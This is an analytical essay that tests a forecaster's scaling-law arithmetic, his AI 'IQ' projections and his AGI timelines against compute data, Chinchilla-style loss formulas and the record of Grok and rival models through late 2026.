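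**L ∝ C^−0.1**

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. A hundred-million-fold increase is eight such steps, which together multiply the loss by 10^−0.8, reducing it to about 16% of its starting value.

With this formula the loss approaches zero as compute grows, which would mean that a model could predict every word of a text it had never seen. No model can do that, because a writer can often continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, use a formula that allows for this:

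**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, which they identify with the entropy (the inherent unpredictability) of natural text. The second term is the error that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited training. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the formula to the results:

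**L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28**

Training Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With that much compute, the formula gives the lowest loss for a model with about 800 billion parameters trained on 83 trillion tokens. The size term is 0.037 and the data term 0.044, so the total loss is about 1.78. With 100 million times as much compute, and the best balance of parameters and tokens, the loss falls to 1.70. The table compares this with Wang's law, applied to the same starting loss.

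| Measure | At 4 × 10^26 FLOP | After 100-million-fold growth | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under Wang's law | 1.78 | 0.28 | 16% |
| Total loss under Hoffmann's formula | 1.78 | 1.70 | 96% |
| Part above the floor | 0.082 | 0.005 | 6% |

Wang's law takes the loss far below the floor of 1.69, which is impossible if that floor is correct for the text in question. Under Hoffmann's formula, the extra compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor, which measures what the model could still learn, by 94%, even more than Wang's 84%. Total loss falls only slightly, equivalent to going from choosing among 5.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 5.5, because most of the remaining loss is uncertainty that no amount of training can remove.

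The total loss could also hide important improvements because it is an average over all tokens. In a long mathematical proof, most words are easy to predict once the main idea is known. A model that learns to find that idea may improve its predictions for only a few words in thousands, so its average loss hardly changes even though it can now solve the problem. Conversely, a model could remove much of the avoidable error by learning rare names and formatting, without reasoning any better. Neither row of the table shows which skills a model would gain.

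The forecast also extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit the formula. The largest fixed compute budget that Hoffmann and colleagues tested was 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Grok 3's training already used about 130,000 times as much compute, and Wang's endpoint is 13 trillion times as much. The best model for that much compute would have 3.6 quadrillion parameters and would train on nearly two quintillion tokens. That is far more text than the public internet contains, so developers would have to reuse text or generate most of it, and the formula was not fitted to either case.

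Researchers disagree about the numbers even within the range of the original experiments. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and got a significantly different fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate held up well. But a developer can follow that advice on dividing a compute budget without knowing how low the loss will eventually go.

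Curves that fit the same training runs about equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the same type of formula to each in the usual way. They then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well, and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute in each set. Depending on the curve, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of this spread arose because the usual method had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fitting error still differed by a factor of about 75. Wang extrapolates over a factor of 100 million using a single exponent, and he gives no range for it.

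### From loss to IQ

Wang then gets the range of 900 to 1,200 by assuming that a model starts with an IQ of 150 and that its IQ doubles each time the loss halves. A fall in loss to 16% of its starting value is about 2.7 halvings, which gives an IQ of roughly 950. Rounding up to three halvings gives 1,200.

The rule makes IQ inversely proportional to loss, so the forecast depends heavily on which loss is used. The IQ in 2030 would be 157 using the total loss from Hoffmann's formula, or about 2,600 using only the part of that loss above the formula's floor. Wang's figure of 1,000 falls between them only because his power law has no floor and he chose an exponent of 0.1.

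The hardware errors matter little because, when the rule is combined with the power law, IQ grows as C^0.1, so doubling IQ takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Leaving out the custom hardware and the last factor of two reduces the growth in compute to 50,000-fold, but the forecast IQ is still about 440. Also replacing the factor of 250 for faster chips with Rubin Ultra's 25 lowers it to about 350. Wang could overestimate compute by a factor of 20,000 and still forecast an IQ far above any human's.

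IQ test makers rank people against others of their age and convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 150 means a person did better than all but about one in 2,300 people. A score of 200 would correspond to one person in 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive. Above that level there is no one to compare with, so no test could give a score of 1,000, and nobody could check in 2030 whether the forecast had come true.

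Doubling an IQ has no fixed meaning either, because the scale has no true zero. Someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. If test makers had set the average at 0 instead of 100, the person who scores 150 would score 50. Doubling that would give 100, which is 200 on the usual scale, while doubling 150 gives 300. The result of Wang's rule therefore depends on where test makers chose to set the average.

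The starting score of 150 has a similar problem. In people, the skills that IQ tests measure tend to go together, so a high score on a set of puzzles helps predict how well a person will do at other mental work. A language model may do very well on the puzzles and still fail at tasks most people find easy, especially if similar puzzles were in its training data.

Wang attached caveats to the result and gave an IQ of 400 as an alternative. Under his rule, an IQ of 400 would require the loss to fall to 37.5% of its starting value, which takes about 18,000 times as much compute. That is much easier to defend as a hardware forecast than 100 million. But it is no better as a measure of intelligence, since 400 is 20 standard deviations above the human average and no test can measure that either.

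## Scaling as the road to AGI, tested against results

Wang also makes a simpler case for scaling that doesn't depend on the IQ calculation. He argues that models get better with more training compute, so faster growth in compute brings AGI sooner, and the company that builds fastest should end up with the best model. He expected that company to be xAI.

### The argument at its strongest

Wang sees progress as a series of accelerations, from Moore's law to AI compute growing fivefold a year, and then to xAI's compute growing 11- to 15-fold every six to nine months. A lead in compute is also harder for rivals to copy than published research. A gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

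Wang names four other drivers of progress, and more chips help with all of them:

- Synthetic data is training text that models write themselves. It helps when developers run short of good human text, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and throw out the wrong ones.
- Reinforcement learning improves with the number of attempts a model can make.
- Longer reasoning spends more operations on each question when someone uses the model.
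- AI could improve its own hardware by helping to design better chips, which would make everything else cheaper.

The thesis could therefore hold despite a slowdown in pretraining, because a company with spare chips could use them for the other methods. But how much a developer gets from each chip depends on how good those methods are. If a rival gets three times as much from each chip, xAI needs three times as many chips to match it.

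### How fast compute has grown

The rate of 5 times a year is well supported. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown at about that pace since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. It estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3, released in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, which is also 5 times a year. Two models alone would be weak evidence, because if the GPT-4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the annual rate could be anywhere from 2.8 to 8.8.

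Most of this growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of training grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year, while the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly 5 times a year. Performance per dollar alone doubles every 1.7 years, which is close to Moore's law. Growth faster than that can last only as long as developers' budgets keep growing.

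Wang's rate for xAI has a narrower basis. Grok 2, released in August 2024, took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Grok 3 used 15 times as much six months later, which matches the top of Wang's range. But if compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, the largest training run in August 2024 would have been about seven times the size of Grok 2's. So a factor of about seven in the 15-fold jump came from xAI catching up with the long-term trend, and the remaining factor of about two was the growth expected over those six months.

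For a few months xAI probably had a large lead in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventh as much as Grok 3. The GPT-4.5 figure is much less certain, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For the same reason, it can't be used to test whether compute explains those scores.

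Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, only 9% more than Grok 3. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague statements by xAI. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but developers now disclose so little that later runs may well have been larger.

The table shows how large a training run would have been by November 2026 if compute had kept growing from Grok 3's level at each rate. The last row uses Epoch AI's current estimate that Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the most of any known data center, and assumes the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

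| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 8 × 10^27 | 17 |
| 11 times every nine months | 1.2 × 10^29 | 270 |
| 15 times every six months | 6 × 10^30 | 13,000 |
| All of Colossus 2 for 90 days | 4.7 × 10^27 | 10 |

Even with the whole site to itself, xAI would need about five months to complete a run that just kept up with the general trend. At Wang's slowest rate, it would need more than six years.

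Training would also have become unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 200,000 chips running for 51 days, and cost $490 million. Elevenfold growth every nine months is about 24-fold a year. Allowing for cheaper computing, the cost of a run would rise 16-fold a year, to $8 billion after one year and about $130 billion after two. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed growth of only 4.6 times a year in its median scenario. Epoch AI had already lowered the investment assumed in that scenario because the first version implied an unreasonable demand for power by 2030.

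### The June 2025 test

In June 2025 Wang proposed a test of the scaling thesis. If pretraining still produced gains, Grok 3.5 and its successors should be the best models, with Grok 5 following in early 2026.

xAI never released Grok 3.5 and went straight to Grok 4. At its launch the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 first on its general index of intelligence, three points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-5 overtook it the following month. Wang's prediction was therefore right for a few weeks, but the result says little about pretraining. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with three trillion parameters, according to a statement by Musk that the AI analyst Alan D. Thompson records, and xAI credited much of Grok 4's improvement to reinforcement learning.

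Grok came close to the top again in the summer of 2026. When xAI released Grok 4.5 on July 8, Musk said it was close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*. In August Grok 4.6 scored 59 on Artificial Analysis's index of agentic tasks, which require a model to use tools and work through many steps by itself. This tied it with Claude Opus 5 for first place, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Grok 4.6 also came first on CursorBench, a coding test, with 70.8% against 70.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The margin is negligible, but Fable cost about six times as much per task, $17.32 against $2.81, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026).

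Anthropic then advanced faster than xAI. In September Musk said Grok 4.7 matched Opus 5.0 but not 5.1, and hoped that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). On November 10 he wrote that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) adds that he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months. Musk had an incentive to rank his own model higher, so his admission is good evidence that Grok was behind.

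Grok 5 has missed Wang's date by most of a year. xAI had planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. On December 7, Grok 5 was still unreleased and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). If Musk's latest estimate of two or three months from November is right, Grok 5 will arrive in January or February 2027.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain the whole delay. Musk said in December that a team including engineers from SpaceX's Starlink and Starship programs had spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's software for training and running models. Wang's method doesn't account for this kind of work, because it assumes a company can turn new chips into a better model almost as soon as the chips are running. SpaceX was also renting out capacity to Anthropic and, as Willison notes, to Google.

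Its compute helped xAI, founded in 2023, join the leading developers within two years. That is a success for Wang's view, though the compute didn't keep xAI in front. Grok's falling behind doesn't show that more pretraining has stopped improving models, nor does its earlier rise show that the gains continue, because xAI's rivals were scaling up too.

### Parameter counts as a guide to Grok 5

In April 2026 Wang wrote about parameter counts. That month Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with six trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5. In November 2025 he had said Grok 5 would have six trillion, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4.

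A parameter count alone does not determine training compute, because the amount of training data also matters and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose xAI trained a six-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens. If the model used all its parameters for every token, training would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times as much as Grok 3. If it used a tenth of them, training would take less compute than Grok 3 did. xAI has not announced the number of active parameters or the training compute for Grok 5.

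Recent Grok models have also been smaller than Grok 3. In June 2026 xAI finished training Grok V9-Medium, which has 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then in public use, according to Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026). Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion. It is very likely better than Grok 3, which would mean xAI has improved its models without adding parameters.

Other developers are also trying to get better performance from fewer parameters. The Chinese company Zhipu built its GLM-5.4 model to run some of its layers repeatedly, and 新智元 reports that it reputedly performs like models three or four times its size. Running a layer again still takes compute, so a method like this saves more memory than compute.

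### The dates for AGI and superintelligence

Wang forecast a debatable AGI in 2025, clear AGI and debatable superintelligence in 2026, and undeniable superintelligence in 2027. These forecasts are hard to score because the adjectives describe how much people will argue about a model, not what it must be able to do. Grok 4 came out in 2025, as Wang expected, but the AGI part of that forecast could hardly have failed, because almost any strong model could count as a "debatable" AGI. People were already debating in 2023 whether GPT-4 was one.

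"Clear" AGI in 2026 is a stricter forecast, and it looks wrong with less than a month to go. In November 2025 Musk gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of being AGI. In September 2026, when a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. He may not want to credit a competitor's model with AGI, but if AGI were already clear, he could hardly present it as something his next model would achieve.

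The forecast of debatable superintelligence has held up much better, mainly because of results in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). In October, OpenAI had posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026). A superintelligence would have to excel in other fields too, but results like these make it a serious question whether AI has reached that level. When Wang made the forecast, few people would have expected that by 2026.

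Wang was therefore more accurate about the speed of progress than about which companies would make it. Anthropic and OpenAI produced the mathematical results, not xAI, whose growth he had used to set his dates. The forecast for 2027 is still unresolved.

### How much of the progress came from compute

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows that a change of method can matter as much as a larger cluster. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. This partly supports Wang, who counted longer reasoning among his drivers. But other developers also adopted it without needing the largest data center.

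Developers are also getting more out of the chips they have. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Better efficiency accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. The cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of even the slowest decline.

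The clearest evidence about pretraining comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published a record of how well its base models had predicted its own code. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

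More compute alone could hardly have caused this. Under a power law, for the loss to fall seven times as fast, the factor by which compute grows each year would have to rise to at least its seventh power. If OpenAI's compute had been growing fivefold a year, it would now have to grow about 78,000-fold a year. Better methods or better data probably account for most of the change. Some of it could come from training data that resembles the test code more closely, which would lower the loss without making the models much more capable.

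Wang was right that more pretraining could still improve models. But the forecasts did not account for a developer speeding up pretraining so much without a matching increase in chips.

One likely reason is that AI now helps with the research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear goals, which are the easiest to train on.

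Wang had expected AI to speed up its own development, but mainly through better hardware. If the gain comes through research, the developer with the best model has an advantage that competitors can't match just by buying more chips. Compute would still matter a great deal, because researchers need it to test ideas, and an AI that suggests more experiments will use more of it. The most defensible version of Wang's thesis is that developers need enormous compute to compete, but the ranking among those that have it depends on how they use it.

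### What Wang writes about risk

A March 2026 post by Wang lists rockets, regulation, capital and bottlenecks as risks, all of which could slow data center construction. The list doesn't cover what a superintelligent system might do if its developers lost control of it, or how people might misuse one, although Wang expects undeniable superintelligence the following year. Wang has considered the dangers of a powerful technology before, in the essay on the military uses of nanotechnology.

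The omission also affects Wang's dates, which assume that nobody will choose to delay the next step. He treats regulation as an outside obstacle, like a shortage of electrical transformers, but governments and developers are more likely to slow down if AI becomes as powerful as he predicts.
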